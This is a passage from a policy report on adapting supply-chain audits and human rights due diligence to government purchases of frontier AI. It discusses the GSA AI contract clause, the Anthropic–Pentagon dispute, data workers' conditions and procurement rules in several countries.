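Despite these failures, audits do find problems. In the data from Short and colleagues, auditors reported about two fewer violations at a factory's third audit than at its first, after accounting for other differences. The factories may have improved, but they may also have learned what auditors look for. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies conditions under which codes of conduct and monitoring are more likely to coincide with better labour standards. These associations do not prove that audits caused the improvement, but they are a reason to improve audits before abandoning them.

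BAFA, the German supply chain regulator, has published guidance on how companies should choose and use standards, audits and certificates. According to Rothermel and colleagues, BAFA treats a certificate as an indication that a company is meeting its duties, but not as protection from enforcement. A certificate may also count in the company's favour when BAFA sets a fine. The official explanation of the law allows companies to use outside auditors if the checks are independent and adequate, but the companies remain responsible.

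Another German guide, the KMU Sorgfalts-Kompass for small and medium-sized companies, similarly recommends supplier checks as a source for the risk analysis and suggests combining site visits with existing purchasing trips. BAFA's list of the law's duties also includes a complaints procedure and immediate action when a company finds a violation. An auditor's visit cannot replace either. For example, a worker whose employer takes her passport months before the next audit needs someone to call in the meantime.

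Rothermel and colleagues complain that BAFA describes problems without solving them. BAFA warns of a conflict of interest when a company pays its auditor, but doesn't explain who else should pay. It also warns that suppliers may bribe auditors, but doesn't explain how a company could find out. The Gujarat experiment offers a central fund as an answer to the first question and back-checks as an answer to the second. A single company could hardly set up such a fund, but an industry association or a group of public buyers could, much as Electronics Watch's affiliates already share the cost of monitoring.

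The lawyers also say that many companies rely heavily on audits and often choose a standard because it is cheap or widely used. They add that some companies then overlook risks at certified suppliers because they follow up too rarely or do not consult the people affected. The lawyers cite a complaint against the German supermarket chains Edeka and Rewe over wages and pesticides on South American banana farms. The complaint involves certification by the Rainforest Alliance.

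Under the German approach, the benefits agency could use an outside assessment of the model as evidence, but would remain responsible for its decision to buy. It would also have to check the assessment against other evidence, such as claimants' complaints, caseworkers' corrections and its own tests. If the assessor found no errors in the earnings rules but advice centres kept reporting that payments had been wrongly stopped, the agency would need to investigate both the assessment and the assistant.

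### Design features for an AI buyer

The evidence for the following features varies considerably. The Gujarat results come from a randomised experiment on pollution, while the case for publishing findings rests mainly on the Accord. Some features also conflict. For example, rotating assessors makes them less likely to become too friendly with the company, but each new team needs time to learn how the company works.

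| Feature | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the vendor or developer chooses the assessor | Companies look for lenient assessors | Strong for the Gujarat package as a whole |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee that covers the full work | Assessors depend on the company or skip costly tests | Strong for the Gujarat package; Short and colleagues also found fewer reported violations when suppliers paid |
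| A second team repeats a random sample of tests, and accuracy affects the assessor's pay | Assessors invent or soften results | Strong for the Gujarat package; suggestive for the bonus alone |
| Assessors have relevant training and rotate between companies | Assessors miss problems or become too friendly with managers | Moderate, from comparisons of audits at the same factories |
| The report states what the assessor did not examine | Buyers draw false reassurance from a narrow inspection | The audit at Rana Plaza; no direct test |
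| Workers and affected people can report problems safely between visits | Companies stage conditions for the inspection | The Accord and Electronics Watch's cases; no direct test |
| Assessors publish their findings and the progress of repairs | Other buyers and affected people cannot correct or use the results | The Accord, where other features were also at work |
| The buyer must act on serious findings | Accurate reports change nothing | The Accord; in Gujarat, the regulator already had strong penalties |

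## Does a supply chain resemble a frontier AI developer closely enough?

Frontier AI has a supply chain in the ordinary sense. People label training data, miners extract the metals used in chips, and data centres draw on local water and electricity. Human rights due diligence fits these parts with little change, because investigators can find the workers and neighbours who are harmed. It fits less well once the developer has sold access to the finished model.

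### Data workers, minerals and data centres

Data workers prepare and check the examples that developers use to train models. Many are content moderators who screen posts for social media companies, and their decisions also become training data. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identified 17 firms that supply data work, mainly to North American and European clients, and found such work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries.

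They also surveyed 81 current and former workers, who could skip questions. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month, compared with an average of $590 in Kenya. Contracts were often short, and 38 of 62 workers said they worked more than eight hours a day. When the researchers asked about problems at work, 54 of 63 reported high emotional stress, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

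The survey cannot show how common these conditions are across the industry. A content moderators' union distributed the questionnaire through its own network, most respondents had already left their jobs, and nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya. Only three respondents worked solely as data labellers.

Other accounts support this, however. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenyan data labellers are still underpaid and are organising through their own association. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people who do small tasks for online platforms, some at home, as independent "work providers". A developer would not necessarily avoid the problem by hiring in a rich country. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, covers low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protection.

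*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from this work while avoiding responsibility for supervising the workers or setting their wages. Due diligence was designed for this kind of arrangement. In one of the OECD's examples, a company buys images to train a system that detects skin cancer, and the supplier's workers label graphic pictures without any mental health support. The company is directly linked to the harm, and may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying the images without addressing the problem. A frontier developer that buys labelled data is in the same position.

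Electronics Watch's methods should also work here, but its local partners would first have to find the workers. Pidoux and colleagues report that some firms hire African workers remotely and have no office on the continent, while others call their business "call centre services" and their moderators "customer service representatives". A buyer could ask the developer to name its labelling contractors and to ensure that confidentiality agreements do not stop workers from describing their working conditions.

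Dropping a bad contractor may hurt the people the buyer wants to protect. Two of the study's co-authors lost their jobs moderating Facebook content when the client moved the project from one outsourcing firm, Sama, to another. They believe the firm was retaliating for their advocacy.

The material inputs are even more familiar. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco describes harm to workers at both ends of the hardware's life, from Congolese cobalt miners to the people who sort discarded servers. For minerals, a buyer can adopt the smelter checks that electronics companies already use. An inspector can visit a data centre and measure how much water it takes from a dry river basin.

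These harms are harder to connect to one purchase, because a developer may use the same chips for dozens of models and the benefits agency accounts for a tiny share of their use. In the EU, the agency could more easily defend a condition on the data centre that runs its assistant than a condition on every chip the developer owns.

Regulation could reach further. The UN human rights office wants due diligence duties for data brokers and infrastructure providers as well as developers, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. But García Salamanca notes that the office also found gaps between jurisdictions. As with clothing supply chains, there may be no single state that oversees the whole process when a company collects data in one country, has it labelled in another and sells the system in a third.

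### After the model is delivered

The comparison becomes weaker when the harm comes from the model's use.

| | Clothing factory | Frontier model | Consequence for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers most of the harm | Workers, during production | Users, people subject to decisions, and strangers, after delivery | No workforce to interview about most harms |
| What an inspector examines | A building, its records and its staff | Software that the developer can replace overnight | Test results apply to one version |
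| Choice of suppliers | Many factories | A handful of developers | A threat to leave carries little weight |
| Evidence of likelihood | Past fires, injuries and wage theft | Many recorded errors, but no precedent for some catastrophes | No past frequency for the worst harms |

A factory worker knows when her employer locks the doors, but people harmed through an AI model may not know it was involved. A claimant may never learn that an AI assistant misread their file, and a patient whose hospital closes after a cyberattack cannot know which model the attackers used. The developer may not know either. The OECD notes that a company with a general-purpose system may be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships.

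Due diligence still covers such harm, but complaints will reveal less of it than they do in a factory. The UN human rights office warns that errors become harder to detect and correct as automated decisions become normal, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The benefits agency would therefore have to look for errors itself, for instance by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without the assistant's summaries.

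Factories, like models, can change after an inspection, as RINA said happened at Ali Enterprises. But a faulty model update can reach every customer on the same day, while a locked factory door endangers only the people in that building. Models are easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can run thousands of tests on a model but cannot start real fires in a factory to check whether workers can escape.

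Governments have few frontier developers to choose from, and they often want more from them than a product. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes the United States, and increasingly the United Kingdom, as responding to AI companies as their customers and business partners. British officials call some of these arrangements "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because the officials plan to develop the tools further. If that label takes a deal outside the purchasing rules, human rights conditions in those rules will not apply to it. A minister who hopes a developer will invest in the country also has a reason not to threaten the company.

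The small number of frontier AI developers makes them a useful control point, since one good investigation can serve hundreds of public buyers. Unlike a retailer, a state can also pass laws.

The most serious difficulty is judging likelihood. The OECD's examples of likely harms involve a type of system that people have repeatedly misused and a chatbot that 20% of users say has shared violent content. Both examples rely on past incidents, so a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out would look unlikely until it had harmed someone. Capability tests can show that a model could help with such an attack, but not how many people will try or whether defenders will stop them.

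### Ranking two harms from the same model

Suppose the benefits agency has to rank two harms. In one, caseworkers relying on faulty summaries wrongly refuse 2,000 claims a year, and 40 of the claimants lose their homes before they can win an appeal. In the other, criminals use the same underlying model to attack hospitals and payment systems across the country, and 500 people die. The developer puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 10,000 a year, while an outside assessor puts it at 1 in 100.

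| | Wrongful refusals | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Lost income and some lost homes | Deaths and interrupted medical care |
| People affected | 2,000 a year | 500 dead and millions without services |
| Reversibility | The agency can repay money but may not be able to restore a home | Nobody can reverse a death |
| Likelihood | Already happening | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year |

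The cyberattack ranks first because it is worse on every measure of severity. The disagreement about likelihood does not affect the ranking, which is useful when the only estimates come from people with an interest in the answer. If the agency instead multiplied deaths by probability, the attack would cause an average of one death every 20 years by the developer's estimate and five deaths a year by the assessor's. The developer could then move the attack down the list by defending a lower estimate.

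However, the Guiding Principles also give priority to harms that could not be remedied if the response came late. PRI, an investor network, quotes this rule in its guidance on choosing which companies to examine first. The rule clearly covers a claimant who faces eviction on Friday. The agency can help her this week and question the developer about cyber safeguards next week, so it has to choose between the two tasks only if they need the same staff or money.

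Severity does not determine how much the agency should spend on either harm, or how unlikely a catastrophe must be before the agency may ignore it. A ranking that disregarded likelihood completely would put the most extreme scenario first for every model, since people can always imagine something worse than 500 deaths. A severity ranking also does not establish which test results would make the model safe enough to buy.

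The comparison with a supply chain leaves open whether refusing to buy would help. If an AI assistant's summaries caused an agency to make wrongful refusals, the agency could end them by switching off the assistant. But choosing another developer would not stop criminals from using the first developer's model.

The categories of involvement create a further problem. The agency causes the refusals, but the criminals obtained the model separately and did not use the assistant in their attack. The attack is therefore arguably not even directly linked to the agency's operations, so due diligence might not require the agency to do anything about the more severe of the two harms. The agency's fees help pay for the model, but its share is probably too small to count as a substantial contribution. The state as a whole still has a duty to protect the patients, though lawyers disagree about whether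 that duty covers a catastrophe with no precedent.

### Human rights or safety engineering?

The best case for treating catastrophic AI risk as a human rights matter rests on the right to life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) starts from the state's duty to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, extends this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats". The threat does not have to be imminent, and a state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. The threat does not have to be caused by humans either, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters. A state may also be responsible for harm abroad from activities on its territory.

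Druzin and colleagues add the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse failing to act against serious and irreversible harm. They conclude that states must regulate AI even though experts disagree about how likely disaster is. Their approach also has a practical advantage: human rights courts and committees already exist and can hear complaints, whereas no international tribunal deals with AI safety.

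The weakest step in the argument is from climate change to AI. The committee explicitly endorsed precaution for environmental harm, and Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI by analogy. In a case about rising seas, the committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years ahead but did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life. The European Court has sometimes set a much higher bar by requiring a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Residents near a Swiss power station lost their case because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. A future patient in an unknown hospital would find it even harder to show such a danger from AI.

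The right to life also does not bind the developer directly under international law. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their products are safe, since developers hold most of the information, but acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute about pulp mills.

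The first argument for safety engineering is that it would resolve what the severity ranking left undecided, because an engineer would define the unacceptable capability before testing. For example, a developer might have to withhold a model that could take over a defended hospital network in more than one attempt in 100, unless specified safeguards blocked such attacks. The assessor would not need to identify a future victim or decide what the right to life requires. The developer would also know in advance which result would stop the release, so it would have less room to reinterpret a bad result.

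Volker Türk, the UN high commissioner for human rights, has argued by analogy from other industries. In the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, a transcript of a discussion on AI governance, he says that a new medicine may go through 10 to 15 years of trials and review, and asks whether AI receives the same care. He also argues that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because safety standards exist.

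But thresholds for aircraft draw on decades of crashes and near misses. For an unprecedented cyberattack, the figure of one in 100 would be partly a guess, and somebody would have to decide whose safety it protected and who could challenge it. A threshold based on averages can also hide unfairness, because an assistant that is right 99% of the time might make most of its mistakes with disabled claimants.

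Linis-Dinco objects to any use of the language of risk, because it turns violations into probabilities that companies can manage or accept. The objection is strong for the wrongful refusals, because the agency knows they are happening and should not describe 2,000 of them as a tolerable error rate. It is less convincing for the cyberattack. That has not happened, and the only way to protect people from it is to make it less likely or less damaging.

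Others think precaution goes too far. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Waiting makes sense if early mistakes are small and reversible, but not if the first serious one is a catastrophe. Even Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided regulators choose the cheapest measures that achieve it. That gives a buyer some guidance on spending, though it still has to judge how large the margin should be.

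The two approaches are compatible. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) already puts human rights harms and the factors that could lead to catastrophe into one assessment. Human rights law can establish that the state owes people protection and that they can demand an explanation and a remedy. Engineering thresholds can determine when a developer has to stop. The benefits agency needs human rights law mainly for its own decisions about claimants, and engineering thresholds mainly for the developer's decisions about the model. The agency can't set cyber thresholds itself, so a specialist public body would have to set them for all buyers.

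### When the buyer is the source of harm

When a retailer buys shirts from a factory that locks its workers in, the harm is a side effect of the purchase. A security ministry, however, may buy a model because it can search millions of private messages for dissidents. The harm is then the purpose of the purchase, and conditions that the ministry writes for its vendor will not restrain the ministry itself.

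Companies have already dealt with governments of this kind. Linis-Dinco cites the telecommunications company Telenor, which handed customers' data to Myanmar's military junta, and firms that sold spyware to government clients in Indonesia and Thailand. Developers therefore have to carry out due diligence on public buyers. In another of the OECD's examples, a company sells a worker-monitoring system to an employer whose record makes abuse likely, and the employer uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because it built a tool suited to such abuse without enough safeguards and supplied it to that customer. By the same reasoning, a developer could contribute to repression if it sold a surveillance tool to a police force known for tracking journalists.

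Linis-Dinco criticizes the OECD for asking companies only to "consider" such matters. A firmer duty would help, but a developer that refuses a government confronts a customer that can also regulate it, investigate it or exclude it from other contracts. Few clothing factories have customers with such powers. Among AI developers, the best-known example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

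Giving governments more leverage over developers could therefore make some harms worse. The benefits agency could use it to obtain stronger safeguards, but an intelligence agency could use it to have safeguards removed. Ordinary due diligence is designed for buyers that want to reduce harm, so it offers little protection against those that do not.

That protection has to come from outside the purchasing department. The UN human rights office wants oversight bodies to have the powers and resources to monitor violations. Türk adds that human oversight requires an identified person with the time, competence and independence to change or stop a system. A claimant who receives a refusal letter can at least appeal, but someone under secret surveillance usually does not know there is anything to contest. A court or oversight body would therefore need access to the classified contract and to records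 of how the ministry uses the model.

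## What do governments now require of frontier AI vendors?

Most of the AI terms that governments now put in contracts protect the government's own information. The most detailed example is clause 552.239-7001 from the General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for the US civilian government, which took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations so that officials could use it immediately, and formal rulemaking is to follow. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, the procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026) expects other agencies to use the clause as a template because it is the most visible AI clause proposed for government-wide contracts. Purchases under the GSA contracts that may include it total tens of billions of dollars a year.

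### The American clause

The clause applies when an agency buys a large language model, or a product with one as a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. It covers chatbots, agents and document tools, but not models that a contractor uses only inside its own business. If the benefits agency were American, the clause would cover its assistant because staff put claimants' files into it. The integrator would be the prime contractor, responsible to the agency for its subcontractors.

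The main duties concern data. In each draft, GSA kept ownership of what officials put into a model and what the model produced, and barred vendors from training other models on either. The final version also protects "government usage context", meaning records of officials' model use that reveal how the government works. For example, a vendor could infer from a sudden rise in questions about housing fraud that the agency was planning an investigation, even if nobody at the vendor had read any files.

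According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must also use its best efforts to carry out due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It shows compliance by passing the clause down to subcontractors, collecting their attestations and documenting its checks. This due diligence requires the integrator to check whether a subcontractor will follow GSA's rules. It does not require the integrator to check whether the assistant could cause a claimant to lose their home, as human rights due diligence would.

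An attestation is a signed statement of compliance, and officials may never ask for the evidence behind it. The certificates in the clause against human trafficking have the same weakness. Tillipman also pointed out that, under the June draft, the contractor decides first, inside its own systems, which records count as government data. The government could request existing documents, but the contractor did not have to record what it had decided or why. GSA has since defined the disputed term, which makes the rule clearer for honest contractors but does not help officials detect violations by dishonest ones.

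The clause extends to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but a company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. A developer that hosts the model itself is covered because claimants' files reach its servers. But if a cloud provider runs the model and the developer never receives the files, the developer is arguably not covered, even though it trained the model that misread the earnings rule.

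### How industry changed the clause

GSA's first draft, released in March 2026, went much further. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's or developer's discretionary policies. Contractors could have used only American AI, with no foreign components, and would have had to make efforts to keep the system free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

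The law firm Baker Botts noted that developers often make a model refuse questions it cannot answer reliably, so a ban on refusals could conflict with the draft's requirement for truthful answers. It also doubted that anyone could define American AI. A typical system might combine a model from an American company with training data labelled in Kenya and chips made in Taiwan.

GSA published a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of the contract and to commercially available features. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models from American companies instead of avoiding all foreign components, and they would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA also wrote separate flow-down clauses for developers, operators,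 integrators and service providers.

More than 75 comments followed, and companies disagreed about who should be responsible for a model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia objected to placing duties on developers of open models, who may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider to standards for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of government suppliers said contractors cannot guarantee that a model is neutral or force its developer to reveal the model's intermediate steps.

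If GSA had accepted every company's fair point about its own limits, nobody would have been responsible for a fault that began in the model and reached a claimant through an integrator's product. GSA kept the prime contractor responsible and tied the duties of everyone below it to the handling of data. This was close to Nvidia's position that obligations should follow the data rather than "the model's authorship".

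*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the other late changes. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and capped a contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning a system at 25% of the affected order. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final clause strengthens the government's position by allowing suspension at any time.

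### Does the clause reach training, testing or security?

The clause requires a contractor to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. This could help claimants, since an assistant that flagged uncertainty about part-time earnings would do less damage than one that guessed. However, an integrator that buys access to a finished model has no say in how the developer trained it.

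The wording also leaves room for political pressure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that an administration with an agenda could interpret it broadly, but he considers the final version much less open to abuse than the earlier drafts (quoted in Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

The government may run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Officials could use this right to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but testing the finished product would not show them what the developer had found in its own tests. The clause does let them request documents and testing methods in connection with the unbiased AI principles. The government therefore appears to have a clearer contractual claim to a developer's tests for political bias than to its tests for help with biological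 weapons.

The most useful safety provision requires a contractor to notify the government within seven days of a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes outputs less accurate. The benefits agency could then suspend the assistant and repeat its tests, although caseworkers might already have relied on the altered model for a week. In its first draft, GSA also asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one. That would have let the benefits agency find a new error before it affected payments.

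The security duties protect the government's data, not the model. A developer could fully protect claimants' files but leave its model weights exposed to a thief or a disloyal employee. Neither the first draft nor the published accounts of the final wording include a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights or follow a safety framework (a developer's policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond). Some companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but that promise is separate from the clause.

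### The White House memoranda

The clause gives claimants no right to an explanation or an appeal. For American agencies, such protections come from memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, ensure human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

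These practices resemble several steps of human rights due diligence, but the definition may not cover tools that only inform staff decisions. The benefits agency could argue that its caseworkers make the decisions and the assistant only summarises files, so the summary is not a principal basis for any decision. If that argument succeeded, the practices would not apply to the tool that led staff to stop several hundred people's payments. A senior official can also waive individual practices.

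A second memorandum from April 2025, M-25-22, directs agencies buying AI to avoid dependence on one vendor, to bar vendors from training on non-public government data without consent, and to favour American AI. Contracts should also secure what an agency needs to meet the practices for high-impact AI. GSA's first draft did this by letting officials request the information they needed for an impact assessment.

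In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB's December 2025 guidance, M-26-04, tells agencies how to write these principles into contracts. Agencies should obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a channel for reporting biased outputs, and a model or system card, in which the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A system card may cover dangerous capabilities, so an order about political bias could also give procurement officials safety information. But they would be requesting the card to check neutrality, and OMB does not set a safety result that would rule out a purchase.

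Tillipman objects more generally to governing AI through contracts, because agreements between two parties lack the accountability, deliberation and permanence of statutes. GSA's drafts illustrate the problem. Within seven months, and without a vote in Congress, the agency proposed banning model refusals, narrowed its licence, and then rewrote who was responsible for what.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

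In July 2025 the developer Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two later failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

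According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

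Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's orders and one designation. In April, GSA restored Anthropic's earlier status in civilian purchasing. In August, Lin ruled for the company, calling the government's record "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that she found the designation was "unlawful retaliation".

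The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the challenge. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems.

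The Pentagon can therefore still restrict its own use of Claude and its contractors' use of it on defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. He also said that the law required less intrusive measures than a designation usually reserved for companies from adversary countries, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The company maintains that the government punished it for disagreeing and could do the same to any contractor with unwelcome views. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control rests with the president and the department,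 "not with a technology company", according to heise online's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon*.

Blanche's argument has some force. Voters can remove a president but not the managers of an AI company, and a military that has built a model into its systems cannot easily work around a supplier's restrictions during a conflict. These are reasons to choose another supplier or settle the terms before signing, but they do not explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude in a business unrelated to defence.

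### Leverage in both directions

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms but could not make the Pentagon accept the company's limits, and the Pentagon could not obtain unrestricted use of Claude. The Pentagon's strongest leverage was its power over other companies. A ban on all business with Anthropic would have forced defence contractors to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, one of their largest customers. A benefits agency has no comparable power and could at most stop paying for its own assistant.

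Even that threat may be weak. During the dispute, civilian agencies could buy Claude for $1 per user through OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals. In September Anthropic extended the offer to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). A developer that charges almost nothing loses little revenue when an agency leaves, although it may care about future sales or its standing with the government. The agency's staff may also come to depend on the model before anyone has negotiated its normal price.

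The dispute could also discourage the due diligence that the OECD expects developers to carry out on government customers. Anthropic's two limits look like an example of that due diligence, but if such limits can lead to a government-wide ban, other developers have a reason not to set any. GSA's first draft would have extended the Pentagon's position to civilian purchasing by banning refusals, and the final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service.

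A statute would be a better way to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it chose and would not leave the decision to a company. Until legislators pass one, a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" protects people only as well as existing law does, and a developer's refusal may be the only other restraint.

### The EU, Chile, Britain and Canada

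The EU's model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, deal more directly with people affected by a system. They are optional for public buyers. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, and allow for human oversight. The supplier must also meet agreed levels of accuracy and cybersecurity, and help the buyer explain individual decisions. A lighter version covers other systems.

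The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but exempts some that only perform a preparatory task. The benefits agency could claim this exemption for its summaries, much as an American agency could deny that such summaries were a principal basis for its decisions. The benefits agency could avoid the argument by choosing the full clauses anyway, but the integrator would then have to make promises about training data that only the developer can confirm. The clauses cover the system a supplier delivers and largely leave the developer's duties for its general models to the AI Act.

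Chile's standard tender terms, which include fairness measures, suit projects in which a supplier builds a data science or AI system for an agency and controls the system's data, design and tests. An integrator that builds on a frontier model controls only the final product and could do little about a bias that arose when the developer trained the model.

The British government relies mainly on general procurement law, guidance and publication requirements. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, buyers can exclude suppliers for certain kinds of misconduct, and ministers can put a company on a debarment list. The government's *AI Playbook* advises officials on buying and using AI, and a separate policy note encourages them to ask how suppliers use AI. Central departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public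 or deal with the public directly. The benefits assistant would need a record even if it did not influence decisions, because it answers claimants' questions. An advice centre might learn about the assistant from the record, but publication would not by itself correct a wrong summary.

Canada's rules come closest to covering the benefits agency's problem. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so the agency's use of caseworkers would not exempt it. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter rules on, for example, outside review and human involvement. The department must also give people an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it.

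The Canadian directive also requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems when needed for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders review them. But it was designed for automated decisions, not frontier models, and a developer that sells only hosted access may refuse to open its model to a department's auditors. The directive also does not address how that developer tests for catastrophic misuse.

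### Exclusion by country of origin

Some politicians want to exclude models because of their country of origin. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called for barring Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record reported the proposal in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs warned that many American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, already use such models, and that removing them later would take years.

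GSA's clause does not require contractors to pass its foreign-control rules down to the suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exemption does not cover models with only their weights published. The distinction makes sense if the worry is tampering, because outsiders can check training data for manipulation only if they can see it.

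Buyers may favor a rule based on a model's country of origin mainly because origin is easy to check. A Chinese developer may also come under pressure from its government, and a buyer might never find a flaw hidden among a model's billions of parameters. But an origin rule would exclude some models that an agency could run on its own servers, without sending data to a developer.

The US ban on goods from Xinjiang is also based on origin, but it addresses a specific abuse there, and an importer can overcome the presumption with evidence. Under a flat ban on Chinese models, a Chinese developer could not become eligible by testing more thoroughly or securing its weights better, while an American developer with poor safety practices would remain eligible. The ban would therefore give no developer a reason to become safer, even if it protected the government from foreign interference.

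The table shows what each set of terms covers on paper, not how well officials enforce it.

| Regime | Data | Outputs | Effects on people | Developer's safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Yes, in detail | Yes, with a government right to test | No direct rights for affected people | Very little, mainly notice of weakened safeguards |
| OMB memoranda | Yes | Yes | Yes, for high-impact uses | Only indirectly, through system cards |
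| EU model clauses, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes, including help with explanations | For the system supplied, but little on the underlying model |
| Chile's standard terms | Yes | Yes, including fairness measures | Partly, through analysis of bias | No |
| UK law and guidance | Yes | Partly, through guidance | Partly, through published records | No specific duty |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, including explanation and challenge | No, apart from access for audits |
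| House chairs' proposed ban | No | No | No | No, only the developer's country |

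## What can a government buyer check without the developer's help?

The benefits agency's contract gives it few rights against the developer, but anyone can get some evidence. Developers publish safety documents, sell access to their models and sometimes report what has gone wrong. The documents are the easiest to obtain. An official can learn from them what a developer promised or reported, but would need other evidence to find out what it did.

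### Disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, if they materially change it, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

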